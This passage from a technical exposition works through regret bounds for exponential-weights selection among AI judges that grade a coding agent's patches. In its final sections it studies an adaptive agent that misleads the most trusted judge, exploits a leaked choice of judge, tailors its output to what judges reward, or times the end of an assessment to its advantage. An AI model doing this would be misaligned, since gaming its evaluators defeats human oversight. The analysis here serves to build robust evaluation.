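$$M_t(\eta) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_{t,i}}\right)$$

At a constant rate, $M_t$ is $-1/\eta$ times the $\ln(W_t/W_0)$ from the earlier proof. It behaves like a soft minimum of the total losses, close to the smallest total when the rate is very high and rising to the average of all totals as the rate approaches zero. By Jensen's inequality, lowering the rate never lowers $M_t$.

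Within round $t$, Hoeffding's lemma gives $M_t(\eta_t) - M_{t-1}(\eta_t) \ge \hat\ell_t - \eta_t/8$, as before. The rate falls between rounds, which can only raise the soft minimum. Summing over all rounds, with $M_0 = 0$, gives the left-hand inequality below. The right-hand inequality holds because the sum inside $M_T$ includes the best evaluator's term.

$$\hat L_T - \frac18\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t \;\le\; M_T(\eta_T) \;\le\; L^*_T + \frac{\ln N}{\eta_T}$$

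The regret is therefore at most $(\ln N)/\eta_T + \frac18\sum_t \eta_t$ for any sequence of rates that never rises. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves the same bound with slightly different bookkeeping. Now set $\eta_t = c\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ and use $\sum_{t=1}^{T} 1/\sqrt t \le 2\sqrt T$:

$$\hat L_T - L^*_T \;\le\; \left(\frac1c + \frac c4\right)\sqrt{T \ln N}$$

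The expression in brackets is smallest at $c = 2$, where it equals 1. With this choice, the decreasing rate guarantees a regret of at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ after any number of rounds $T$, which is $\sqrt2$ times the bound for a known horizon. For eight judges, the decreasing-rate bound is 46.1 after 1,023 patches. The next table compares the bounds for these judges at three possible stopping points.

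| Rule | 100 rounds | 1,023 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate for the true length | 10.2 | 32.6 | 102.0 |
| Constant rate for 100 rounds | 10.2 | 57.3 | 514.9 |
| Constant rate for 10,000 rounds | 51.5 | 56.2 | 102.0 |
| Doubling trick | 23.7 | 76.3 | 276.7 |
| Decreasing rate | 14.4 | 46.1 | 144.2 |

The decreasing rate has the best bound of the rules that don't need $T$. A constant rate still has a lower bound if the team's guess is right to within a factor of 5.8, the point at which the wrong-guess factor reaches $\sqrt2$. For a run of 1,023 patches, any guess between about 176 and 5,960 would do. (Whether some other rule could bring the factor below $\sqrt2$ is the subject of the next section.)

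After 10,000 rounds on the alternating patches described earlier, the decreasing rate has a regret of about 71, compared with 503 for the fixed rate chosen for 100 rounds.

In each round, the decreasing rate is proportional to the rate the selector would choose if that round were the last. Luo and Schapire point out that treating each round as the last fails for some algorithms, such as the exact minimax rule. Their method averages the weights the selector would use for each horizon still possible, according to an assumed distribution over horizons. They calculate that a uniform distribution up to a huge number leaves the weights nearly equal regardless of the evaluators' records, and that an exponential distribution doesn't work either. But they find a family of distributions for which the regret stays of order $\sqrt T$ at every true horizon. In their experiments on a related problem with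 linear losses, the method had lower regret than the doubling trick and many other rules.

The previous section gave a smaller bound for a team that knows in advance that its best judge will make few errors. *Prediction Learning and Games* explains how the selector can do without that knowledge by basing its rate on the loss of the judge that is currently best, instead of on the round number. The leading term of the bound then doubles to $2\sqrt{2L^*_T\ln N}$, which is 28.8 if the best judge errs 50 times.

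### Why published constants differ

Many accounts use $\eta_t = \sqrt{8\ln N/t}$, which seems natural because it is the best constant rate with $T$ replaced by $t$. They give different bounds for it. The textbook's Theorem 2.3 gives $\sqrt{2T\ln N} + \sqrt{(\ln N)/8}$, or 65.7 in the example. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) cites the same theorem with $(\ln N)/8$ as the last term, which gives 65.5.

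In the derivation above, the rate $\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ corresponds to $c = \sqrt8$, so the bracket is $1/\sqrt8 + \sqrt8/4 \approx 1.06$ and the bound is 48.9. Both published figures are correct but larger than necessary. Chernov traces the difference to the textbook's proof, which follows the currently best evaluator from round to round and counts the effect of each reduction of the rate twice. That proof gives $(2/\eta_T - 1/\eta_1)\ln N$, whereas the argument with the soft minimum gives $(\ln N)/\eta_T$. The two expressions are equal when the rate is constant.

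These figures assume losses between 0 and 1. If the losses span an interval of width $b$, the last term in Hoeffding's lemma is $\eta^2 b^2/8$, the best decreasing rate is $\frac2b\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, and the bound is $b\sqrt{T\ln N}$. A team whose judges grade patches from 1 to 10 might use the distance between the judge's grade and the reference grade as the loss, which can be as large as 9. The team should divide these losses by 9 before using the formula for losses between 0 and 1. Otherwise the weights react nine times too strongly to every error, and the bound, measured in rescaled losses, rises from 46 to about 210.

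### When one judge is steadily better

On the worst sequences, a constant rate tuned to the correct number of rounds has lower regret than the decreasing rate, but the decreasing rate does better when one judge is clearly better than the rest. Suppose again that one judge is always right and the other seven are always wrong. After 1,023 rounds, the constant rate of 0.1275 has a regret of about 16.7. The doubling trick has a regret of about 42.5, because it has to find the good judge again in each of its ten epochs. The decreasing rate has a regret of about 1.7, nearly all of it from the first four rounds.

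The constant rate is slow here because it has to be small enough to allow for possible noise over 1,023 rounds. At 0.1275 per error, the seven bad judges keep more than half of the total weight until each has made 16 errors. The decreasing rate starts high, so the weights shift quickly in response to early errors. By the time the rate is low, the good judge is so far ahead that the others still have almost no weight.

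Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, use this extreme case to prove that the regret of both the constant rate and the doubling trick keeps growing in proportion to $\sqrt T$, however easy the problem. For the decreasing rate they prove the opposite. Suppose that the losses of each round are an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the best judge's expected loss is lower than every other judge's by at least $\Delta$. With three or more judges, the expected regret against that judge is then at most

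$$\frac{4\ln N + 25}{\Delta}$$

after any number of rounds. Their proof splits the run in two. In the early rounds chance can still hide which judge is best, and the worst-case bound limits the damage. This phase lasts for a number of rounds of order $(\ln N)/\Delta^2$, so it costs on the order of $(\ln N)/\Delta$. Afterwards the best judge's lead grows steadily, and the combined weight of the others shrinks so quickly that their remaining contribution adds up to a finite amount. No rule can improve on the order $(\ln N)/\Delta$.

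The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for the team's 1,023 patches. With eight judges and a margin of 10 percentage points, the bound is 333, and it becomes smaller than $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ only after about 53,400 patches. But the constants come from the proof, and the results in simulations are much better. Mourtada and Gaïffas simulated ten evaluators, one that errs 30% of the time, two that err 40% and seven that err 50%, and averaged over 50 runs. The regret of the decreasing rate levelled off at a small value, close to that of the rule that follows the best record, while the constant rate and the doubling trick did clearly worse. When two evaluators tied for the best place, every rule had regret of order $\sqrt T$, but the decreasing rate still did better than the other two because it dropped the eight bad evaluators sooner. They recommend the decreasing rate even to someone who knows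 $T$. That seems right for a team whose judges differ visibly in quality, since the disadvantage is 13.5 extra errors in a worst case that may never occur.

The assumption of independent rounds is doubtful for patches, which often arrive in batches from the same repository. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) relaxes it and proves regret bounds that don't grow with the number of rounds, provided that the dependence between losses fades quickly enough over time and each evaluator's average quality stays the same. Ito allows an adversary to alter losses by a total of $C$. The decreasing rate keeps its advantage in that setting, with additional regret of order $\sqrt{C(\ln N)/\Delta}$.

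A very small margin is harder to exploit. Suppose one judge copies the best judge's verdicts but makes one extra error in every hundred patches. The copy is never right where the original is wrong, so the selector could safely drop it early. At the decreasing rate, however, the copy still has about 40% of the original's weight after 1,000 patches. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the regret in such cases can again reach order $\sqrt T$ when the margin is suitably small. In this example the loss is small, at most ten errors in 1,000 patches.

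Rules that set the rate from the observed losses can do better. AdaHedge, for example, lowers its rate only as far as the observed losses require. In the forecasts of US economic growth by Ballarin and colleagues, AdaHedge and the rule that follows the model with the best record so far were among the most successful ways of combining models. Ito describes another rule, which lowers its rate according to $V_T$, the sum over all rounds of the variance of the judges' losses under the selector's weights. Its regret is at most $4\sqrt{V_T\ln N} + 2\ln N + \frac12$. For eight judges and 1,023 patches, this bound is below 46.1 if the variance averages less than about 0.05 per round. For the variance to be that low, judges with about 95% of the weight would have to be right or wrong together on a typical patch.

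### Large pools with many near-copies

A pool of 800 judges may consist of only eight models, each with a hundred slightly different prompts. The team would like a guarantee that depends on the eight. The previous section's argument about near-copies provides part of it, and it also works with decreasing rates. If at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judges have a total loss of at most $L$, the selector's expected loss exceeds $L$ by at most

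$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\eta_T} + \frac18\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 1/8, but the rates are too high because they still depend on $\ln 800$. The bound is 54.2, compared with 82.7 for 800 unrelated judges and 46.1 for a pool of eight. A rate based on $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ would lower the bound to 46.1, but the team would have to know $\varepsilon$ before the first round.

Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009), in *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, designed a rule called NormalHedge that needs neither $\varepsilon$ nor $T$. It has no learning rate at all. For each judge it tracks $R_i$, the selector's total loss minus the judge's total loss so far, and sets $R_i^+$ to $R_i$ if that is positive and to 0 otherwise. After each round it searches for the scale $c$ that solves

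$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\left(\frac{(R_i^+)^2}{2c}\right) = e$$

and then makes judge $i$'s weight proportional to $\frac{R_i^+}{c}\exp\left(\frac{(R_i^+)^2}{2c}\right)$. A judge that has done no better than the selector gets no weight. Suppose one of eight judges errs on the first patch. The selector has lost 1/8, so $R_i$ is −7/8 for the judge that erred and 1/8 for the others. The next round's weights are 0 and 1/7. The excluded judge returns once its total loss falls below the selector's.

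The guarantee compares the selector with the top $\varepsilon$-quantile of the pool, which is the judge at position $\varepsilon N$ when the team sorts all $N$ judges from lowest total loss to highest. For $\varepsilon = 1/8$ and 800 judges, that is the hundredth best. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\varepsilon)} + \ln^2 N$ for all $T$ and all $\varepsilon$ at once. With a single learning rate, exponential weights can match the first term for one chosen $\varepsilon$ but not for all of them.

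The constants in NormalHedge's bound are large. In long runs the bound approaches $\sqrt{3T(1+\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$, which would be about 97 for 1,023 rounds and $\varepsilon = 1/8$. The full bound for a finite run is higher. Even for eight judges, it is about 476 after 1,023 patches, close to half of all rounds, so it gives the team in the running example no useful guarantee.

NormalHedge looks more attractive in simulation. Chaudhuri and colleagues created 126 distinct options, made a few of them slightly better than the rest, and ran 32,768 rounds with different numbers of copies of each option. The copies didn't change NormalHedge's regret, because copying every option equally often leaves the average in the equation for $c$ unchanged, so each option and its copies together keep the same share of the weight. A version of exponential weights with a rate based on $\ln N$ and the variance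 of the losses did worse with more copies, because the larger $N$ raised its rate, except when there was only one good option and the higher rate helped.

Real pools rarely contain equal numbers of copies of each judge, and quantile bounds help when the good judges are the ones with many copies. If the best judge is instead a single model alongside 799 variants of weaker ones, $\varepsilon$ has to be 1/800 for the bound to compare against it, and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ equals $\ln N$.

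### Averaged scores under squared loss

The number of rounds drops out of the bound altogether if the selector reports a weighted average of the judges' probabilities and pays the squared distance from the reference verdict. The previous section stated this result, a regret of at most $2\ln N$ at $\eta = 1/2$. The value 1/2 comes from the curvature of $f(x) = e^{-\eta(x-y)^2}$, whose second derivative is

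$$f''(x) = 2\eta\left(2\eta(x-y)^2 - 1\right)e^{-\eta(x-y)^2}$$

This is never positive as long as $2\eta(x-y)^2 \le 1$. Since $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, the largest rate that always meets the condition is $\eta = 1/2$. The function is then concave, so the average of $f$ over the judges' reports is at most $f$ of the average report. This is the step behind the previous section's inequality $W_t/W_{t-1} \le e^{-\hat\ell_t/2}$. Multiplying it over all rounds and comparing with the best judge's term gives

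$$\frac{e^{-L^*_T/2}}{N} \;\le\; \frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\le\; e^{-\hat L_T/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat L_T - L^*_T \;\le\; 2\ln N$$

The bound of about 4.2 for eight judges holds whether the team grades a hundred patches or a million, so there is no reason to lower the learning rate. But the selector has to report the weighted average of the judges' probabilities. If it draws one judge and reports that judge's probability, the concavity argument no longer applies.

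The pool of evaluators can also be very large, because the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of its size. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*, study a system that checks which passages of a document contain the evidence for an answer and predicts the outcome of each check beforehand. They treat every possible pattern of outcomes as an evaluator and run exponential weights over all of them. If a single stretch of text holds the evidence, a typical document in their data has at most about 8,200 patterns, so the regret under squared loss is at most about 18. They also note that knowing the horizon would still help for very short runs, where always reporting 1/2 is safer because it loses exactly 1/4 per yes-or-no outcome. With eight evaluators, this strategy has a smaller regret bound than exponential weights only up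 to 16 rounds.

A regret of 4.2 measures additional squared loss, not additional wrong merges. If the team merges whenever the averaged probability is above 1/2, each wrong decision has a squared loss of at least 1/4, so the number of wrong decisions is at most four times the total squared loss. Suppose the best judge's squared loss averages 0.05 per patch, or about 51 over the whole run. The selector's total squared loss is then at most 55.3, and the team makes at most 221 wrong decisions.

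## How much an unknown number of rounds must cost

Exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ when the team knows $T$ and at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ when it doesn't. The factor of $\sqrt2$ between these bounds applies only to this method, and another method might lose less by not knowing $T$. Finding the loss that no method can avoid requires comparing the best possible guarantees with and without knowledge of $T$. For two evaluators, both guarantees are known exactly.

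### Two judges and a known horizon

Suppose the team has only two judges and exactly one of them errs on each patch. Patches on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the regret, so an adversary gains nothing by including them. Let the gap $g_t$ be the absolute difference between the two error counts after $t$ rounds. If a fair coin decides who errs, the gap is the absolute value of a random walk. It moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, except that from 0 it always rises to 1.

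In a tied round the selector loses 1/2 on average, whatever its weights, and the best record stays the same, so the regret rises by 1/2. In any other round, let $p$ be the weight on the trailing judge. The regret rises by $p$ if the trailing judge errs and falls by $p$ if the leader errs, which averages to zero. The gap likewise rises by 1 in a tied round and by zero on average in the others. The expected regret of every selector is therefore half the expected gap:

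$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[g_T] \approx \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\sqrt T$$

Over 1,023 patches, about 25.5 rounds begin with a tie, counting the first, and the regret is about 12.8.

Thomas Cover found a rule in 1967 that matches this lower bound. Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, give its regret as at most $\sqrt{T/2\pi} + 1/2$ on every sequence in which one judge errs per round. In round $t$, a judge that trails by $g$ errors gets the weight

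$$p = \Pr(S_{T-t} > g) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S_{T-t} = g)$$

where $S_r$ is the sum of $r$ fair coin flips, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. This is the chance that the trailing judge would overtake the leader in the rounds after the current one if all errors were coin flips, with an exact tie counting half. Cover's method needs on the order of $T^2$ steps of computation before the first round. Greenstreet and colleagues replaced the random walk with Brownian motion, its continuous counterpart, and obtained a rule that takes constant time per round and accepts any losses between 0 and 1. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{T/2\pi} + 1.3$.

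For two judges and 1,023 patches, exponential weights with the right constant rate guarantees a regret of at most 18.8 errors, about six more than the optimal guarantee. A better proof can't remove the difference, because in long runs some sequences bring the regret of exponential weights arbitrarily close to its bound.

### Two judges and an unknown horizon

A bound that holds at every $t$ has to hold at the worst moment of the run. The coin-flipping adversary can therefore wait until the gap happens to be large and stop there, instead of accepting the average gap at a fixed round. Luo and Schapire proved that with two evaluators this freedom raises the unavoidable regret by a factor of at least $\sqrt2$, to $0.564\sqrt t$. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, found the exact value. The best possible guarantee at every $t$ is

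$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sqrt t \approx 0.653\sqrt t, \qquad \gamma \approx 1.30693,$$

which is 1.64 times Cover's optimum.

The constant $\gamma$ comes from how large a gap the adversary can wait for. Suppose it stops at the first round $\tau$ in which the gap is at least $c\sqrt\tau$. If the expected regret is then at least half the expected gap, it is at least $\frac c2\,\mathbb{E}[\sqrt\tau]$, so on at least one sequence the regret reaches $\frac c2\sqrt t$ at the stopping round $t$. A larger $c$ gives a stronger bound but a longer wait. With $c = 1.3$, half of all walks stop after two rounds, because the same judge has erred twice and the gap of 2 exceeds $1.3\sqrt2$. Some of the others continue so long that the average waiting time is infinite.

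Very long waits break the link between regret and gap. The changes in regret outside tied rounds are fair bets, which average to zero at any fixed round. But someone who plays a fair coin game until they are a dollar ahead will eventually win that dollar, even though every bet was fair. Harvey and colleagues prove that the bets still average to zero if $\mathbb{E}[\sqrt\tau]$ is finite. The probability that the wait exceeds $u$ rounds falls roughly as $u^{-k}$, where $k$ is 1 for $c = 1$ and gets smaller as $c$ grows. The expectation is finite only if $k$ is above 1/2, and $k$ reaches 1/2 exactly at $c = \gamma$. The adversary can therefore use any $c$ below $\gamma$. Numerically, $\gamma$ is the positive solution of

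$$\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^4}{24} + \frac{x^6}{240} + \dots = 1,$$

where the general term is $x^{2k}/(2^k\,k!\,(2k-1))$. At 1.307 the first three terms already add up to 0.996.

Harvey and colleagues also give a rule that attains the bound. They construct a function $R(t,g)$ that limits the regret after $t$ rounds when the gap is $g$. The trailing judge gets the weight $\frac12\left(R(t,g+1) - R(t,g-1)\right)$, which is very nearly

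$$p \approx \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{erfi}(g/\sqrt{2t})}{\operatorname{erfi}(\gamma/\sqrt2)}\right), \qquad \operatorname{erfi}(x) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^x e^{z^2}\,dz,$$

and zero once the gap is larger than about $\gamma\sqrt t$. Since $R(t-1,g)$ is never more than the average of $R(t,g+1)$ and $R(t,g-1)$, the regret rises in each round by at most as much as $R$ does, whichever judge errs. Both start at zero, so the regret never exceeds $R$. After 1,023 patches, $R$ is about 8.9 if the judges are level and 20.9 if they are at least 42 errors apart.

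The next table compares the weights that four rules give to a judge ten errors behind the other, in a run of 1,023 rounds.

| Rule | Round 501 | Round 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover's rule, $T$ known | 33% | 2% |
| Exponential weights, constant rate for the true $T$ | 32% | 32% |
| Optimal rule without $T$ | 37% | 41% |
| Exponential weights, decreasing rate | 32% | 37% |

With 23 patches left, a lead of ten errors is nearly decisive, so Cover's rule almost drops the trailing judge. If the run might continue for another thousand patches, the same lead could easily be due to chance, and a selector that had dropped the trailing judge would make many extra errors if the lead reversed. No set of weights suits both cases, so the guarantee must be weaker when $T$ is unknown.

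For two judges and 1,023 patches, the decreasing rate guarantees a regret of at most 26.6. Of this, 12.8 is unavoidable even when the team knows $T$, and another 8.1 is unavoidable when it doesn't. The remaining 5.7 comes from using exponential weights. Harvey and colleagues note that the bound $\sqrt{t\ln N}$ is the best possible for exponential weights with rates proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, so a better proof alone would not remove this last part.

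Harvey and colleagues show that an adversary can repeatedly bring the selector's total regret arbitrarily close to $\frac\gamma2\sqrt t$, even after a warm-up period of any length in which regret isn't counted.

### A random horizon, real or pretended

Not knowing $T$ doesn't always increase regret. Suppose $T$ is random and independent of the losses, and both the selector and the adversary know its distribution. Luo and Schapire prove that when exactly one evaluator errs in each round, the best expected regret is then the same as if both sides had learned $T$ at the start. The optimal selector averages its weights over the possible horizons, as in the method described earlier. The result doesn't extend to all losses between 0 and 1.

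If a run ends with probability $\delta$ after each round, the optimal regret for two evaluators is $\frac{\sqrt2}{4}/\sqrt\delta$ for small $\delta$ (Calder and Drenska, 2026, *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*). For an average length of 1,023 rounds, this is 11.3, compared with 12.8 for a fixed run of that length. It is lower only because the average of $\sqrt T$ is smaller than the square root of the average $T$. The additional 8.1 errors in the previous example therefore come from requiring a guarantee that still holds if the stopping point depends on the evaluators' records. A team needs that guarantee if it ends its trial as soon as one evaluator has a convincing lead, or if the system being assessed can influence when grading stops.

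The team rarely knows the probabilities of different horizons. Treating each round as the last makes the regret of Cover's rule grow in proportion to $T$. When no rounds remain after the current one, the rule gives a trailing judge no weight and tied judges 1/2 each. An adversary can make judge A err when the two are tied, then make judge B err once it leads, and repeat. Every two rounds the selector loses 1.5 and each judge loses 1. After 1,023 patches the selector has lost 767 and the better judge 511, a regret of 256.

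Exponential weights avoids this failure because it still spreads its weight across the evaluators in the last round. If its learning rate is set as though round 1,000 were the last, the rate is still below 0.1, so a lead of one error hardly affects the weights.

For minimax rules such as Cover's, Luo and Schapire instead average over a pretended distribution of horizons. They keep the regret at order $\sqrt T$ by making $\Pr[T=t]$ proportional to $1/t^d$ for some $d > 3/2$. This works because the expected number of remaining rounds grows with the number already played. Under this distribution with $d = 2.35$, a run that has reached round 100 has even odds of ending by about round 167, and one that has reached round 1,000 has even odds of ending by about round 1,670. Under an exponential distribution, the expected number of remaining rounds would be the same at any point, so the selector would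 keep reacting to small leads however long the run became, as it does when the learning rate is fixed too high.

Setting $d \approx 2.35$ gives the lowest bound, about three times the optimum for a known horizon, compared with 3.41 times for the doubling trick. For two judges the bound is about $1.2\sqrt T$, worse than the decreasing rate's $0.833\sqrt T$. In the earlier experiment with linear losses, though, the method had lower regret than the optimal rule for a horizon of 1,000 rounds for roughly the first 450 rounds.

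They also apply the pretended horizon to exponential weights. As $d$ grows, nearly all the probability falls on the current round, and the leading constant in the bound approaches 1. In that limit the method becomes exponential weights with the decreasing learning rate, with the same guarantee of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

### More than two judges

Greenstreet and colleagues list the optimal constants that other researchers found for three and four evaluators when the horizon is known. Calder and Drenska (2026) added the constant for five in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*. As $T$ grows, the optimal regret divided by $\sqrt T$ approaches the solution of a partial differential equation, which Calder and Drenska solved explicitly, with a computer-checked proof. The table shows the regret as a multiple of $\sqrt T$ for long runs.

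| Judges | Optimum, $T$ known | Exponential weights, $T$ known | Optimum, $T$ unknown | Exponential weights, $T$ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.589 | 0.653 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.532 | 0.741 | open | 1.048 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.833 | open | 1.177 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.897 | open | 1.269 |

With few judges, some losses are harder for a selector than independent coin flips. Two judges that always disagree can force a regret of $0.399\sqrt T$, compared with $0.282\sqrt T$ for two independent judges. Pairing judges this way also slightly improves the earlier lower bound of 22.8 for eight judges. If the team's eight judges form four independent pairs, and the two judges in each pair always disagree, any selector's expected regret after 1,023 patches is about 23.4.

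For an unknown horizon, nobody has found the optimum for more than two evaluators. Harvey, Liaw and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*, give the best known guarantee as $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ and the best lower bound for large $N$ as $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$. They use gains from −1 to 1, an interval twice as wide as the one for losses from 0 to 1, so both figures have to be halved:

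$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} \quad\text{(lower bound)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{T\ln N} \quad\text{(decreasing rate)}$$

The lower bound is the one for a known horizon. No later publication appears to have narrowed the gap between it and the upper bound. The exact solutions from 2026 all assume a known $T$ or a known distribution over $T$.

The lower figure may be the true one for large pools. Harvey, Liaw, Perkins and Randhawa conjectured this in their work on two evaluators. The 2022 paper supports the conjecture with a continuous-time model in which the evaluators' scores are independent Brownian motions. In this model, a rule that doesn't know $T$ achieves the known-horizon rate at all times as $N$ grows. A plausible reason is that the best of many independent scores varies little relative to its size, so an adversary gains little by waiting for an unusually high score. But the result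 covers only independent evaluators, and correlated ones might force a higher regret.

With eight judges and 1,023 patches, the best possible guarantee without $T$ therefore lies between about 23.4 and 46.1. The decreasing rate already achieves 46.1, so even a perfect rule that knew $T$ could at best halve the team's bound. Not knowing $T$ changes the constant, but the regret still grows as $\sqrt T$ and the regret per patch still shrinks towards zero. To guarantee at most one extra error per hundred patches, the team needs about 20,800 patches with the decreasing rate, compared with 10,400 with a constant rate set for the correct $T$.

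## When the assessed system responds to its evaluators

An adaptive system is an assessed system whose outputs depend on which evaluators the selector used before. Even a coding agent that never learns from its reviews can be adaptive, because when a judge accepts a bad patch, the merge changes the code the agent works on later. An agent that keeps notes on its reviews, or whose developer retrains it on them, can react more directly, for example by writing long explanations for judges that reward them.

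### Reactions that leave the bound intact

The proof of the guarantee assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so the guarantee holds even if the agent knows every past patch, verdict and weight, as well as the current weights, before it writes the next patch. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) likewise states its version of the bound for any sequence of cost functions. When the agent responds to earlier draws, the selector's total expected loss $\hat L_T$ and the best judge's total loss $L^*_T$ are both random, but $\hat L_T - L^*_T \le \sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ still holds in every run.

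Suppose the agent looks up the weights and always writes a patch that misleads only the judge with the highest weight. If it breaks ties in a fixed order, the eight judges err in turn, as in the earlier example, and the expected regret of exponential weights is again only about 8.1.

Some applications deliberately choose losses against the current weights. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) run exponential weights over a set of candidate classifiers. In each round, they pick the data point on which the current weights put the most mass on the wrong label. The standard analysis still applies, and it shows that averaging the weights over the rounds soon gives a vote that is right on every point.

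A selector that draws one judge per patch must still keep the draw secret until the patch is finished. Otherwise the agent can mislead the drawn judge every time, and the regret can be as high as for a deterministic rule. The team could leak the draw by accident, for example by drawing one judge each morning for the whole day or by putting the judge's name in the agent's instructions. A few leaks do limited damage, because each affected round adds at most 1 to the regret. If the name leaks in 50 rounds, the bound on expected regret rises from 32.6 to 82.6.

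A selector that averages the evaluators' verdicts under a convex loss keeps its guarantees, because it makes no random choice that must be hidden from the system. The decreasing learning rate also keeps its worst-case bound. But there is no longer a guarantee of the much smaller regret that Mourtada and Gaïffas proved when one evaluator is consistently better than the rest, because their theorem assumes that losses are independent across rounds.

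### A bound for a single run

When the selector draws its judges, its actual regret is the sum of two parts:

$$R_T = (\hat L_T - L^*_T) + D_T, \qquad D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ell_{t,A_t} - \hat\ell_t\right)$$

The first part is at most 32.6 in the running example. The second part, $D_T$, measures luck in the draws. Given everything that happened before the draw, each of its terms has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma therefore applies in every round, however the agent reacted earlier, and gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{sD_T}] \le e^{s^2T/8}$ for any $s > 0$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $D_T$ reaches $x$ is at most $e^{-sx + s^2T/8}$. The best choice, $s = 4x/T$, makes this $e^{-2x^2/T}$, a result known as the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Setting it equal to $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

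$$R_T \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{T\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) states the bound in this form. For 1,023 patches and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 39.1, so the regret is at most 71.8 in at least 95% of runs. Raising the probability to 99% adds 9.4 to the bound. The second term is somewhat pessimistic, since a normal approximation with the earlier standard deviation of 16 gives about 26 instead of 39.1 at the 95% level.

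Other derivations give larger constants. In *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting* (2014), the extra term is $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}$, or about 55 in the example. The paper also derives a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln(N/\delta)}$, or about 102, without a separate inequality for the draws.

### When the system can end the assessment

An adaptive system may also influence how many rounds there are. The agent might break the build so badly that the team cancels the project, or its patches might give one judge such a convincing lead that the team stops. For the expected loss $\hat L_t$, the decreasing rate's bound of $\sqrt{t\ln N}$ holds at every round $t$ of every run, so it holds at the last round whatever ended the run.

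For a selector that draws its judges, the luck term $D_t$ still averages zero at the stopping round if the run has a fixed maximum length, so the bound on expected regret still holds. However, a probability bound for one fixed round no longer applies. At $\delta = 0.05$, that bound allows $D_t to rise 2.45 standard deviations above zero when every draw amounts to a coin flip. An agent that can see which patches the team merged wrongly can wait until the draws have been unluckier than that, which is certain to happen eventually if the run has no time limit.

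*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a regret bound for round $T$ is enough when the number of rounds is unknown but at most $T$. If a rule keeps its regret at round $T$ below $B$ with probability $1-\delta$ against every adversary, then with the same probability its regret stays below $B$ at all earlier rounds at once. Otherwise, some adversary could push the regret above $B$ at an earlier round with probability greater than $\delta$. A second adversary could copy the first until that happened and then set every loss to zero, so the regret would stay above $B$ through round $T$ and violate the original bound.

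In the running example, the second adversary is an agent that starts submitting patches so plainly correct that all eight judges assess them correctly. The regret therefore stays below 71.8 throughout the first 1,023 rounds in at least 95% of runs, even if the agent decides when to stop. The argument works only if the original bound covers adaptive adversaries, because the second adversary has to monitor the regret. It also gives a weak bound for short runs. If the agent ends the project after 100 patches, the bound is still 71.8, whereas it would be 22.4 if the team had planned for 100 patches.

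If there is no upper limit, the team can apply the argument to $D_t$ for the limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divide the permitted failure probability among them. Giving the limit $2^k$ a share of $\delta/((k+1)(k+2))$ uses up exactly $\delta$ in total. With probability $1-\delta$, every round $t$ then satisfies

$$D_t \;\le\; \sqrt{2^{k-1}\,\ln\frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{\delta}}$$

where $2^k$ is the smallest power of two that is at least $t$. At round 1,023 this is 63.5, and adding the 46.1 of the decreasing rate gives 109.6. The team pays about 38 errors more in the bound than if it had known that the run could not exceed 1,023 patches.

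### What regret leaves out

All these bounds compare the selector with the judges on patches that were influenced by the selector's choices. For example, an agent might adopt a style after its first review, by either judge A or judge B, and never change it. If A reviews the first patch, both judges err on every other patch from then on, whereas neither ever errs if B reviews it. If the selector draws A, it errs 511 times over the remaining 1,022 rounds. Both judges also err 511 times, so the selector's regret is 0, even though the team would have had no errors if it had used B from the start.

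The comparison that the team cares about needs losses that depend on the whole history. Let $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ if the selector followed judge $a_1$ in round 1, $a_2$ in round 2, and so on. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret against a fixed option as

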